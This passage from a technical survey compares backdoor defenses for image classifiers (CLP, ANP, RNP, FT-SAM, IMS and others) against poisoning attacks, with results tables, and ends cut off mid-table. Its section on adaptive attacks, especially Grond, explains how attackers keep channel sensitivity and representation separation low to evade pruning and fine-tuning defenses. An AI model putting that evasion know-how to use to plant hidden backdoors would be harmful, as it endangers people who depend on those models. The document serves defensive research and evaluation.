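| Blend | 100% → 0.00% | −2.71 | 95.63% → 23.38% | −0.68 |
| WaNet | 99.77% → 18.14% | −8.55 | 99.97% → 99.78% | −4.06 |
| Input-aware | 99.65% → 14.63% | −1.00 | 99.98% → 84.49% | −2.77 |
| AdvDoor | 99.99% → 66.39% | −5.71 | 100% → 100% | −2.82 |
| BppAttack | 99.93% → 2.29% | −1.53 | 92.74% → 2.34% | −1.26 |
| Narcissus | 97.18% → 97.60% | −1.61 | 81.28% → 86.37% | −0.74 |
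| SSDT | 77.78% → 19.31% | −1.37 | 100% → 94.00% | +0.57 |

After CLP, the average success rate of these eight attacks was about 20 percent on CIFAR-10, 27 percent on GTSRB and 69 percent on ImageNet200. Only BppAttack stayed below 10 percent on all three datasets. It also had the highest UCLC on every dataset among the poisoning attacks in the table of UCLC measurements, so this result agrees with the theory.

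### Settings, thresholds and architecture

Of the attacks tested in both papers, the results differ most for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Both papers used ResNet-18 and a 3-by-3-pixel trigger. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the data in their main experiments, while Xu and Koffas poisoned 5 percent. That difference can't fully explain the gap, because Zheng and colleagues also tested a 5 percent poisoning rate and reported an attack success rate of only 6.42 percent after pruning.

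The teams also used different training schedules, which can affect the norms that CLP compares. Chance may have contributed too, since UCLC varies considerably between seeds and neither results table gives a range over repeated runs. A general fault in the later team's use of CLP is unlikely, because CLP did slightly better in the later tests against the other four shared attacks, which succeeded about 0.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 3.8 percent in the original tests.

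*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark study of backdoor attacks and defenses, warns that differences in settings and problems with reproducing methods can lead to unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions. It evaluates 11,492 pairings of attacks and defenses, with four network designs, four datasets and five poisoning rates. This breadth is useful because, as the disagreement over BadNets shows, testing a single network per attack gives little idea of how reliable CLP is.

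A different threshold might have helped in some cases. Xu and Koffas ran CLP with the default settings of its public code, which is how a defender without data would probably use it. The Narcissus and Adap-Blend networks lost so little accuracy under CLP that the threshold u could have been lowered to prune more channels. We can't tell from a single setting whether that would have removed the backdoors.

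Changing the threshold is less promising for BadNets on ImageNet200. A lower u would remove the same channels plus some more, and CLP had already lowered accuracy by nearly 10 points while leaving an attack success rate of 64.86 percent. A higher u would remove fewer channels, so it would probably preserve some accuracy but leave the backdoor at least as strong. The problem seems to be how CLP ranks the channels.

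How well CLP works against WaNet can depend heavily on the network and dataset. After CLP, the attack's success rate was 2.12 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99.78 percent on ImageNet200. The number of classes probably isn't responsible, because Zheng and colleagues reduced WaNet's success rate to 1.57 percent on Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes. ImageNet200 has larger images, and the architecture also changed, so either could explain the difference.

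Another experiment by Xu and Koffas suggests that the architecture matters. They used a faint, optimized trigger and clean-label poisoning on CIFAR-10, without the extra training step that their attack, Grond, uses to evade channel inspection. On InceptionNeXt, CLP lowered the attack success rate only from 96.81 to 96.57 percent and clean accuracy from 87.81 to 87.72 percent. A fine-tuning defense cut the same attack's success rate to 2.37 percent. CLP can therefore fail on this architecture even when the images are small, there are only ten classes, and the attacker doesn't try to hide the backdoor from it.

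InceptionNeXt may need a different value of u, as VGG-16 did. UCLC also varies with architecture. Tajalli and colleagues found that on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, a network backdoored with Narcissus had a UCLC of 13.5, compared with 7.75 for a clean network. On ResNet-18, the values were much closer, at 7.37 and 6.09. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-100, they were nearly equal, at 4.74 and 4.63, though the Narcissus poisoning rate was much lower there.

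### False alarms on clean networks

CLP raises a false alarm when it prunes a harmless channel. Zheng and colleagues report results only for backdoored networks, so it is unclear how much accuracy a clean network would lose. The UCLC measurements give some reason for concern, since clean networks have maximum values similar to those of many backdoored ones. But a high maximum doesn't imply that any channel exceeds its own layer's threshold.

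On CIFAR-10, CLP lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points on the backdoored DFBA network and by 4.75 on the backdoored AdvDoor network. Some of that loss may come from pruning harmless channels that would also have been outliers in a clean network, and some from pruning channels that serve both the backdoor and normal classification. The accuracy figures alone don't show how much comes from each.

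*TARE* (2026) recommends separating these effects by running the defense on a twin network that was never poisoned. It also warns against relying on a low attack success rate alone, because a ruined network that guesses at random gives the attacker's label no more often than any other. In one set of its benchmark runs, it excluded 48 results of the pruning method RNP because the defense had lowered the attack success rate only by destroying the network.

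The clean twin would be especially informative for the BadNets network that lost about 4 points of accuracy under CLP. If the twin also lost about 4 points, the loss would be a general effect of pruning high-norm channels. If the twin lost almost nothing, we could conclude that the poisoned training had changed which channels have high norms, so that they now include some the network needs for clean images.

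## Defenses that disturb the network to expose backdoor neurons

Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP) estimates how strongly a change in the image can affect a channel. A defender can also measure how strongly a change in the channel affects the network's output. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Jiang and Yi, 2024) lists both kinds of sensitivity as properties that researchers attribute to backdoor neurons.

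CLP and the disturbance test can flag different channels. Suppose channel A multiplies its input by 10, and the next layer multiplies A's activation by 0.01. For channel B, the two factors are 1 and 5. With an input of 1, A's activation is 10 and B's is 1. If a defender raises both activations by 10 percent, A changes the output by 0.01 and B changes it by 0.5. CLP would flag A, but the disturbance test would flag B. Unlike CLP, the disturbance test takes later layers into account, but it requires clean images.

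### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang, in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), disturb all of a network's neurons at once. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ can differ between neurons but must stay between −ε and ε. They optimize δ and ξ to increase the error on clean images as much as possible.

Under the same perturbation limit ε, two backdoored ResNet-18 networks made more errors than a clean one. The backdoored networks assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class, although no image contained the trigger. The clean network's errors did not favor that class.

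According to Wu and Wang, backdoor neurons barely activate on clean images but are easy to activate by disturbing the network. Increasing one neuron's weights by 40 percent wouldn't be enough, since an activation of 0.03 would only rise to 0.042. But disturbing the neurons before it can have a much larger effect. Suppose one earlier neuron contributes 5 to a backdoor neuron's input and another contributes −5.2. The sum is −0.2, so ReLU outputs zero. If the first contribution grows by 40 percent and the second shrinks in size by 40 percent, the sum becomes 7 − 3.12 = 3.88, and the neuron activates on a clean image.

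To find the neurons responsible, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a mask m, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. All masks start at 1. The procedure then looks for the masks that minimize

α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max L(m + δ)

L(m) is the error on clean images with the masks in place. The second term is the error under the worst disturbance within the limit, and this disturbance also applies to the biases. The procedure alternates between making the disturbance worse and adjusting the masks to limit the damage. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4. They then prune every neuron whose final mask is below 0.2, and do no fine-tuning.

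Suppose the error is 0.2 without a disturbance and 3.0 under the worst one, so the weighted total is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.44. Removing a backdoor neuron raises the first error to 0.21 but cuts the second to 0.5, for a total of 0.442. Removing a neuron that detects wheels raises the errors to 1.5 and 3.5, for a total of 3.1. The procedure would therefore lower the backdoor neuron's mask and leave the wheel neuron's mask unchanged.

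ANP needs few images because it learns one value per neuron rather than one per weight, and ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons compared with about 11 million weights. Wu and Wang used 500 clean images from CIFAR-10. Averaged over five runs, the attack success rate fell below 1 percent for five of six attacks and to 3.98 percent for the clean-label attack. Clean accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points on average.

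ANP requires small disturbances to affect backdoor neurons more than useful ones. The backdoor neurons don't need to have large weights or be the quietest in their layer. Whether they are more sensitive than useful neurons depends on the strength of the disturbance, ε. With ε = 0.1, a one-step search for the worst disturbance left the Blend backdoor with a success rate of 65.19 percent, and a ten-step search reduced this to 0.90 percent. With ε = 0.4, one step left a success rate of 0.46 percent, but ten steps left 31.34 percent. Wu and Wang explain that too strong a disturbance makes many harmless neurons look sensitive as well.

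A defender can't see these success rates, so Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a network with a known backdoor and reusing them. In their BadNets tests, thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for four architectures, although one, MobileNet-V2, needed a smaller ε.

### Reconstructive neuron pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, damage the network much more severely before looking for the backdoor. Their method, RNP, has three steps:

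1. Train the network to misclassify clean images, changing all its weights, until its accuracy on them is close to chance.
2. Freeze the damaged weights, give each channel a mask that starts at 1, and adjust the masks to make the network classify the clean images correctly again.
3. Return to the original network and prune the channels with the lowest masks.

Clean images barely activate the neurons that detect the trigger, so the first step mainly damages the neurons used for normal classification. Li, Lyu and colleagues found that the damaged network tends to assign every clean image to the target class, so the defender can also identify that class.

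The masks must stay between 0 and 1, so the second step can only turn channels down. Turning down a channel that pushes clean images toward the target class reduces the error, so such channels should end up with low masks. Li, Lyu and colleagues instead describe the network as reusing backdoor neurons to make up for lost clean features. In their experiments, both steps were necessary, and without the damage, the masks didn't lower the attack success rate. If the recovery could change individual weights instead of whole channels, it would largely undo the damage without exposing the backdoor.

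RNP used 500 clean images. The defender prunes as many channels as possible before clean accuracy falls too far, so the threshold on the masks varies between networks. The method assumes that the backdoor and normal classification are separate enough for the first step to damage normal classification while leaving the backdoor intact.

On CIFAR-10, Li, Lyu and colleagues used RNP to reduce the average success rate of 12 attacks from 96.34 to 5.03 percent, compared with 14.25 percent for ANP. Clean accuracy fell from 93.54 to 92.18 percent. For BadNets, RNP pruned 41 channels, while ANP pruned 94. The success rates after the two defenses differed most on feature collision, an attack that makes the network represent triggered images like clean ones. Its success rate was 74.75 percent after ANP and 1.80 percent after RNP.

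RNP had more trouble with poisoning rates of 1 percent or less, and it reduced accuracy too much on small architectures such as EfficientNet. Accuracy after RNP also fell below 30 percent for the clean-label and input-aware attacks when the clean set grew to 5,000 images. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that with more data, the first step also damaged features that were hard to tell apart from these triggers, which led RNP to prune clean neurons.

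### Neuron noise as a detector

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses ANP's disturbance to check whether a network has a backdoor. If the worst disturbance makes the network assign most clean images to one class, that class is probably an attacker's target. The network is probably clean if the images are spread across many classes instead.

The result varied a lot between searches, probably because each search starts from random values. BAN therefore adds a mask over the features just before the final layer, to separate those that classify clean images from the rest. The mask minimizes

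L(m) − L(1 − m) + λ · |m|

L(m) is the error when the network keeps only the features selected by the mask, and L(1 − m) is the error when it keeps only the others. The last term keeps the mask small. Without it, the mask could become all ones, leaving no features for L(1 − m). Xu, Liu and colleagues found this flaw in BTI-DBF, an earlier detector.

The defender then disturbs the neurons, keeps only the features outside the mask, and measures how many clean images the network assigns to a single wrong class. Under the disturbance, removing the masked features made little difference to accuracy in a clean network, but accuracy dropped sharply in backdoored networks.

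BAN requires the network's weights and a small set of clean images. Xu, Liu and colleagues report that its detection success rate is 9.99 percent higher on average than BTI-DBF's, and that it runs 1.37 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as fast on ImageNet200. They tested dirty-label attacks, so these figures don't measure how well BAN detects clean-label ones.

BAN also uses the noise for repair. It fine-tunes the network to label clean images correctly both with and without the noise, which stands in for the unknown trigger.

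### FT-SAM

FT-SAM (2023) is a fine-tuning method based on the observation that backdoor-related neurons tend to have large weight norms. According to Xu, Koffas and colleagues, it corrects these outliers with sharpness-aware minimization. This general training technique finds nearby weights where the error is especially high, then adjusts the original weights to reduce the error there. The search for high-error weights resembles ANP's, but FT-SAM updates the weights instead of learning which neurons to remove.

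Sharpness-aware training can shrink large weights, as a simplified example shows. Suppose two weights in successive layers are 8 and 0.5, which together multiply a signal by 4. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises that factor to 4.8. If both weights were 2, the factor would still be 4, but adding 0.1 to either would raise it only to 4.2. Sharpness-aware training favors the second arrangement because it is less sensitive to disturbances.

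FT-SAM has no pruning threshold because the defender doesn't have to decide which neurons belong to the backdoor. It needs clean images, and Xu, Koffas and colleagues gave it 1 percent of the training data. When they applied it to a BadNets network, a few of the 512 neurons they examined changed far more than the rest. This fits the idea that FT-SAM mainly corrects outliers. If the backdoor neurons had ordinary norms, the method would have less to correct.

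### Results on ordinary attacks

Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested all three repair methods on the same ResNet-18 networks they used for CLP. The table shows attack success rates after repair, with clean accuracy in parentheses. Before repair, the success rate was at least 90 percent for every attack, and clean accuracy averaged 93.4 percent.

| Attack | ANP | RNP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.06% (91.60%) | 13.82% (84.04%) | 2.84% (92.01%) |
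| Blend | 0.33% (93.57%) | 57.98% (94.63%) | 1.73% (92.52%) |
| WaNet | 0.49% (91.08%) | 3.17% (92.86%) | 1.03% (90.89%) |
| Input-aware | 0.71% (92.84%) | 0.42% (92.72%) | 2.87% (92.18%) |
| AdvDoor | 28.83% (91.46%) | 44.60% (90.17%) | 1.23% (92.18%) |
| BppAttack | 2.97% (92.96%) | 5.79% (92.20%) | 1.00% (91.38%) |
| Clean-label attack | 24.43% (91.02%) | 33.60% (82.70%) | 1.91% (91.46%) |
| Narcissus | 49.18% (89.76%) | 94.59% (91.10%) | 23.98% (91.76%) |
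| Adap-Blend | 67.73% (86.48%) | 1.56% (78.63%) | 22.40% (91.23%) |
| SSDT | 0.60% (93.88%) | 3.30% (93.99%) | 0.60% (93.15%) |
| DFST | 3.72% (94.64%) | 12.68% (93.29%) | 0.00% (94.70%) |
| DFBA | 9.55% (88.96%) | 0.90% (88.96%) | 5.24% (86.03%) |
| Average | 15.8% (91.5%) | 22.7% (89.6%) | 5.4% (91.6%) |

FT-SAM was the most consistent defense, with no attack succeeding more than 24 percent of the time afterward. ANP did about as well against many attacks, but the Adap-Blend backdoor still worked two-thirds of the time, even though clean accuracy fell by 6 points.

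On the Blend network, RNP preserved clean accuracy but left much of the backdoor intact, with an attack success rate of 57.98 percent. On the Adap-Blend network, it almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy from 92.74 to 78.63 percent. A defender could see that drop in accuracy but wouldn't know whether the repair had worked.

RNP does much worse in these results than in earlier papers. The table compares attack success rates from tests that all used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and 500 clean images.

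| Defense and attack | Wu and Wang | Li, Lyu and colleagues | Li, Jiang and Yi | Xu, Koffas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP, Blend | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.90% | 0.33% |
| ANP, clean-label attack | 3.98% | 15.20% | 5.47% | 24.43% |
| RNP, Blend | | 0.33% | 1.33% | 57.98% |
| RNP, clean-label attack | | 8.87% | 0.75% | 33.60% |

ANP removes Blend in every research group's tests, but the other results vary between groups. One possible reason is that Li, Jiang and Yi tuned the competing defenses for the best performance against different attacks, which a defender without the trigger can't do. The networks also came from separate training runs, with a poisoning rate of 10 percent in Li, Jiang and Yi's tests and 5 percent in those of Xu, Koffas and colleagues.

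FT-SAM lost some of its advantage on larger datasets. For the eight attacks that Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested on all three datasets, the average success rate after FT-SAM was about 4 percent on CIFAR-10, 11 percent on GTSRB and 33 percent on ImageNet200. CLP did worse on all three. AdvDoor (98.90 percent), Narcissus (83.37 percent) and SSDT (76.00 percent) account for almost all of FT-SAM's ImageNet200 average. The other five attacks each had a success rate below 3 percent.

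### Does fine-tuning beat pruning?

Xu, Koffas and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning defenses are generally more effective than pruning defenses. They suggest this is because pruning changes only a few neurons, while fine-tuning can update all of them.

Fine-tuning shows no general advantage over pruning on the 12 ordinary attacks. Averaged over these attacks, the four pruning methods left a success rate of 29.4 percent and the five fine-tuning methods left 29.0 percent. Pruning does better, at 20.4 percent compared with 25.6 percent, when the oldest method in each group (Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning) is excluded. FT-SAM left a lower success rate than the other fine-tuning methods, which averaged between 28 and 43 percent, so being able to change every neuron isn't enough by itself.

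Fine-tuning can still have an advantage over pruning when a channel serves two purposes. Li, Jiang and Yi removed filters one at a time from networks backdoored by six attacks, and measured how each removal affected the errors on clean images and the backdoor. Some filters contributed to both. Suppose such a channel has two weights of 2, one applied to the output of a wheel detector and the other to the output of a trigger detector. Pruning the channel sets both weights to zero and loses the information about wheels, whereas fine-tuning could keep the first weight and reduce only the second.

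But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the second weight if the trigger detector doesn't activate on clean images. Disturbing earlier neurons can activate the detector, and the second weight then affects the network's output, so fine-tuning can change it. This may be why FT-SAM does much better than plain fine-tuning, which left an average attack success rate of 42.7 percent. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

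Li, Jiang and Yi also found evidence against relying too heavily on weight norms. Penalizing large norms was enough to remove BadNets and WaNet, but not more advanced attacks such as DFST, whose backdoor filters could have small norms. Their method, MNP, therefore first suppresses the neurons that clean images depend on, and uses a separate mask to protect the most useful ones. With 500 clean images, it reduced the average attack success rate across ten attacks to 4.03 percent, compared with 7.60 percent for RNP and 14.31 percent for ANP. Once it had ranked the channels well, MNP needed to prune only 30 from each network.

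### Invertible pruning masks

A pruning method can also check its choice of channels by removing the ones it wants to keep. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called IMS. One mask removes the suspected backdoor channels, and an inverse mask removes channels that only normal classification needs. Neither mask removes the channels that the backdoor and normal classification share. If there were no shared channels, the masks would have to split the network into two separate networks that both still work.

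IMS learns the masks in stages:

1. Find masks such that the network still classifies clean images normally under the main mask, but not under the inverse mask.
2. For each clean image, find a change that makes the original network misclassify it and gives the same wrong prediction under the inverse mask.
3. Adjust the masks so that the network classifies the changed images correctly under the main mask, while keeping the properties from the earlier steps.

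The last two steps repeat. The changed images serve as substitutes for triggered ones. The changes also have to work after the inverse mask has removed the clean channels, so they are more likely to use the backdoor than ordinary adversarial changes, which might exploit any weakness in the network. In most test cases, the changes sent images to the target class more often than chance. The method needs clean images and relies on clean and backdoor behavior differing in at least some channels, even if they share many others.

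Dunnett and colleagues tested it in 288 cases, combining eight attacks, four architectures, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The table shows medians for 2 and 100 clean images per class. SAU is a fine-tuning method based on adversarial examples. Accuracy loss is the study's reduction ratio, and the recovery gap measures how far the repaired network is from giving triggered images their correct labels. All values are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

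| Method | Attack success, 2 / 100 images | Accuracy loss, 2 / 100 images | Recovery gap, 2 / 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 51.4 / 16.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 56.9 |
| RNP | 71.1 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 90.2 / 89.6 |
| IMS | 5.6 / 4.2 | 17.3 / 6.5 | 38.9 / 21.2 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 3.3 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 55.3 / 15.5 |
| SAU | 1.9 / 2.3 | 23.5 / 4.5 | 57.7 / 37.1 |

The recovery gap matters because a network that no longer misclassifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign could still misclassify it as a yield sign. With two images per class, IMS had the smallest gap but lost a lot of accuracy. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better on all three measures.

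After RNP, the median attack success rate was still 80.6 percent and accuracy had not dropped, which suggests that RNP usually pruned almost nothing that mattered. Three of the four architectures were not ResNets, and settings that work well on one architecture may fail on another. IMS's results varied less between architectures than ANP's, but IMS was less effective against some attacks, including Blend and SSBA.

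## Adaptive attacks: what was suppressed and what was measured

Most of the failures described so far involved attacks that were not designed to evade the defense. For example, the Blend backdoor survived Fine-Pruning, and the Narcissus backdoor survived channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP). An adaptive attacker knows which defense the network will face, works out what that defense measures, and tries to keep that quantity close to normal while the backdoor still works. Abbasi and colleagues urge researchers to evaluate defenses against such attackers.

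### What counts as evasion

A claim that an attack evades a defense is testable only if it specifies the defense, its settings and the attacker's access. The attack evades the defense if, after the defender applies it to the attacker's network, the attack success rate is still high and clean accuracy is still acceptable.

The condition on clean accuracy excludes cases in which the defense badly damages the network. For example, reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) almost eliminated the Adap-Blend backdoor but lowered the network's clean accuracy by 14 points. The defense did badly, but the attack didn't evade it, because the backdoor no longer worked.

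The attacker's access matters because someone who supplies the model can adjust its weights until a known test finds nothing, which someone who only poisons training images can't do.

An attack's success rate can also stay high after a defense for reasons other than evasion, and two comparisons help rule these out. The first is with a clean network. If the trigger sends 40 percent of images to the target class in a network without a backdoor, and 45 percent in a repaired one, the repair has removed almost all of the effect the attacker added. The second is with the same attack without the part designed to evade the defense. If this simpler attack survives equally well, that part didn't cause the survival.

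### Silence on clean images

In the paper that introduced Fine-Pruning, Liu and colleagues also attacked their own defense. They assumed the attacker was an outside trainer who fully controls training but doesn't see the images the user will test the network on. They chose such a strong attacker because a defense is more convincing if it stops a strong attacker than a weak one.

The pruning-aware attack makes clean and triggered images activate the same neurons, so the defender can't prune the backdoor without also removing neurons that clean images need. It evaded the defense when the defender used only pruning.

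Liu and colleagues responded by adding fine-tuning. They report that the combination weakened or eliminated every backdoor they tried it on.

A backdoor may survive both pruning and fine-tuning if it combines neurons that are silent on clean images with neurons that are active on them. Pruning by activation finds the silent ones, and fine-tuning can change the active ones that pruning misses. In the earlier example, neuron C had an activation of 1.20 on clean images and 4.20 on triggered ones, and a neuron in the next layer passed on only the part above 3. Fine-Pruning keeps neuron C because it is active. The neuron that reads it is silent on clean images, so fine-tuning doesn't change that neuron's weights. Fine-Pruning would remove this second neuron only if it were in the last convolutional layer, because the method prunes no other layer.

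### Separation of representations

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned images whose internal representations lie far from those of the genuine images in their class. Several attacks keep that distance small. Xu and Koffas describe a 2020 attack by Tan and Shokri in which the attacker controls training and directly reduces the difference between the representations of clean and triggered images. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed with two attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, that controlling only the training data could be enough.

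Spectral signatures looks for the direction in which a class varies most, so a smaller distance between the averages of the poisoned and clean images helps the attacker. Suppose 5 percent of a class is poisoned and the averages are 11σ apart, where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. The poisoned images then add 0.05 × 0.95 × 121σ², or about 5.7σ², to the variance along the line between the averages. This is much more than the variance within either group, so the method should find the right direction. If the attacker reduces the distance to 2σ, the poisoned images add only about 0.19σ², and the direction of greatest variance may have nothing to do with the trigger.

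An attack that reduces this distance still needs neurons that detect the trigger. If the target class is "bird", the final-layer representation of a truck image with the trigger has to resemble that of a bird, so something in the earlier layers has to respond to the trigger and make that change. We should therefore expect these attacks to resist clustering better than they resist methods that examine neurons and weights.

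The repair results partly support this. In SSDT, the attacker controls training and makes the trigger work only on chosen classes, which obscures the difference between clean and triggered representations. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Xu and Koffas, all four pruning methods cut its success rate to 3.30 percent or less, and plain fine-tuning cut it to 0.70 percent.

Adap-Blend did better, largely surviving Fine-Pruning, CLP and adversarial neuron pruning (ANP). But most fine-tuning methods cut its success rate sharply. BTI-DBF(U), which reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it, reduced it to 7.09 percent, with clean accuracy at 89.17 percent. Its average success rate was 66.10 percent across pruning defenses and 33.34 percent across fine-tuning defenses.

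Low separation doesn't always hide poisoned images from a defender who has the training data. Xu and Koffas tested CT, a method that adds clean images with random labels to the training set. The random labels stop the network from learning what the classes look like, but they don't affect the link between the trigger and the target class. If the network still gives an image its training label, the image is probably poisoned. With 5 percent of CIFAR-10 poisoned by Adap-Patch, CT found 1,808 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 116 of the 47,500 others. With 0.3 percent poisoned, it found only 86 of 150 and wrongly flagged 3,825.

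### Concentration in a few channels

Xu and Koffas's attack, Grond, targets the assumption that a few channels carry the backdoor. During training, the attacker keeps CLP's weight-based estimate of channel sensitivity low, so that no channel stands out in its layer. The backdoor then has to spread over more channels, and an outlier test can miss a large group of channels even if all of them are unusual.

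The attacker must control training to do this. The attacker also trains a separate classifier and uses it to compute the trigger, a faint pattern that is the same for every image. The poisoned images keep their correct labels.

The table shows attack success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in parentheses. I-BAU, one of the fine-tuning methods, searches for changes to images that mislead the network and trains it to resist them.

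| Defense | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.04% (93.43%) | 93.51% (94.26%) | 92.91% (94.36%) |
| Fine-Pruning | 99.73% (93.09%) | 96.32% (93.31%) | 90.96% (93.32%) |
| ANP | 94.01% (91.43%) | 91.48% (92.94%) | 84.04% (93.87%) |
| CLP | 87.89% (93.29%) | 87.56% (94.33%) | 86.82% (94.52%) |
| RNP | 85.22% (91.83%) | 94.87% (92.13%) | 84.63% (91.99%) |
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.28% (91.75%) | 85.52% (91.41%) | 82.96% (91.42%) |
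| FT-SAM | 80.07% (92.02%) | 79.17% (92.83%) | 76.92% (92.34%) |
| I-BAU | 93.92% (90.39%) | 91.34% (87.89%) | 79.68% (89.83%) |
| Feature shift tuning | 99.92% (93.27%) | 96.59% (93.21%) | 92.71% (93.44%) |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 99.00% (91.88%) | 88.69% (90.66%) | 91.83% (90.39%) |

Grond's trigger still worked at least 76.92 percent of the time against every defense in the table, so Grond evaded all nine in this setting. None of the 12 published attacks in the same tests evaded all nine. FT-SAM, which corrects unusually large weights, was the most effective defense against Grond at all three poisoning rates.

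Of the defenses here, only CLP measures the exact quantity the attacker suppressed. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points, so it apparently pruned little that mattered for normal classification. The other results show that the same change to training also helps the attacker against defenses that rank neurons differently.

Grond was built around a pruning defense, but its advantage over Narcissus, the ordinary attack that best withstood repair, was fairly small after pruning and much larger after fine-tuning. After the four pruning methods, Grond's success rate averaged 91.71 percent and Narcissus's 84.53 percent. After the five fine-tuning methods, the averages were 93.44 and 64.19 percent.

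### Which part of Grond evades the defenses

Xu and Koffas also trained networks with Grond's trigger but without the component that keeps channel sensitivity low. The table compares the attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Attack | No defense | CLP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Trigger only | 98.61% | 3.97% | 51.77% |
| ResNet-18 | Full Grond | 98.04% | 87.89% | 80.07% |
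| InceptionNeXt | Trigger only | 96.81% | 96.57% | 2.37% |
| InceptionNeXt | Full Grond | 96.86% | 96.87% | 92.02% |

On ResNet-18, CLP almost eliminated the simpler backdoor but barely affected the full one, which is strong evidence that the full attack defeated CLP by holding down channel sensitivity. Holding down sensitivity also helped against FT-SAM, but the trigger alone already had a success rate of 51.77 percent after that defense. Xu and Koffas count the 51.77 percent result as a successful defense under their 60 percent rule.

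On InceptionNeXt, CLP failed whether or not the attacker suppressed anything, so its failure against the full attack doesn't show whether adaptation helped. The evidence that adaptation helped on this network comes from FT-SAM, which stopped the simpler attack but not the full one.

The choice of trigger also matters. When Xu and Koffas replaced the trigger with random noise of the same maximum strength and kept the rest of the attack the same, the success rate was 1.28 percent even without a defense. They then tried a small picture of a car pasted onto the image. In four versions of this attack, the success rate was between 70.66 and 100 percent after CLP, but only between 7.39 and 31.37 percent after FT-SAM. Limiting channel sensitivity therefore protected the attack from CLP even with quite different triggers, but surviving FT-SAM depended on Grond's own kind of trigger.

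They suggest that Grond's trigger works so well because it resembles features the network already uses to recognize the target class. If existing channels respond to such features, the network doesn't need an especially sensitive detector for the trigger. This would explain why a faint trigger can work without leaving conspicuous channels, even though a channel with low sensitivity can't respond strongly to a faint change.

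The component was less useful for other faint triggers. When Xu and Koffas added it to ten existing attacks and repaired the networks with ANP, the attack success rate rose clearly for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend, but only slightly for WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware attack. This fits their view that very faint triggers need prominent internal features.

An attacker who can't control training has a harder task. Xu and Koffas tried to get the same effect on ResNet-18 by poisoning data alone, and tested five versions. The most successful one worked 90.78 percent of the time before pruning and 5.84 percent of the time after CLP, with clean accuracy at 92.81 percent. Data poisoning can still evade CLP, though. Narcissus also only poisons data, and CLP left it almost untouched.

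### Would the trigger also fool a clean network?

Grond's trigger is an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to mislead a classifier. Such changes often also fool networks other than the one they were computed on. If Grond's trigger fooled clean networks too, a high success rate after repair might not mean that the backdoor had survived. Xu and Koffas do not report how often the trigger fools clean networks, but some of their other results provide indirect evidence.

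AdvDoor is the most useful comparison because it was tested with the same trigger and target class as Grond. If a defense removes AdvDoor's backdoor, the remaining attack success rate shows how well the trigger perturbation works on a repaired network.

| Dataset | Attack | No defense | CLP | FT-SAM | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AdvDoor | 100% | 6.13% | 1.23% | 16.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Grond | 98.04% | 87.89% | 80.07% | 93.92% |
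| GTSRB | AdvDoor | 99.99% | 66.39% | 32.26% | 38.20% |
| GTSRB | Grond | 95.36% | 93.19% | 71.84% | 94.30% |
| ImageNet200 | AdvDoor | 100% | 100% | 98.90% | 61.31% |
| ImageNet200 | Grond | 94.11% | 93.83% | 95.05% | 87.75% |

After FT-SAM, the trigger worked only 1.23 percent of the time on the CIFAR-10 AdvDoor network, which still had a clean accuracy of 92.18 percent. The perturbation alone evidently doesn't fool every accurate ResNet-18. The repair could have made the network less sensitive to small changes in general, though, so this is not quite the same as testing a clean network.

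A second check comes from adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images to make it more resistant to them. Afterward, the ResNet-18 with Grond's backdoor correctly classified 62.24 percent of images even when the tester computed a separate perturbation for each one, but the fixed trigger still sent 89.69 percent of images to the target class. Without a backdoor, one fixed pattern should do worse than perturbations tailored to each image, provided the tailored ones are at least as strong. The network must therefore have learned to respond to the trigger.

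On ImageNet200, we can't separate the two explanations. The trigger worked at least 61.31 percent of the time on every repaired AdvDoor network, so it might also often fool clean networks. Grond succeeded less often than AdvDoor after both CLP and FT-SAM, even though AdvDoor doesn't limit channel sensitivity. So the high success rates on this dataset are poor evidence that Grond's adaptation works there. The GTSRB results fall in between, because Grond succeeded much more often than AdvDoor, but AdvDoor still succeeded 32.26 percent of the time after FT-SAM.

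Applying the trigger to a few networks that had never seen poisoned data would settle this question.

### Other networks, repeated runs and thresholds

Xu and Koffas tested Grond on four other convolutional designs against three fine-tuning defenses. They computed the trigger either on the design under attack or on ResNet-18. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at a 5 percent poisoning rate.

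| Network | Trigger computed on | No defense | FT-SAM | I-BAU | Feature shift tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
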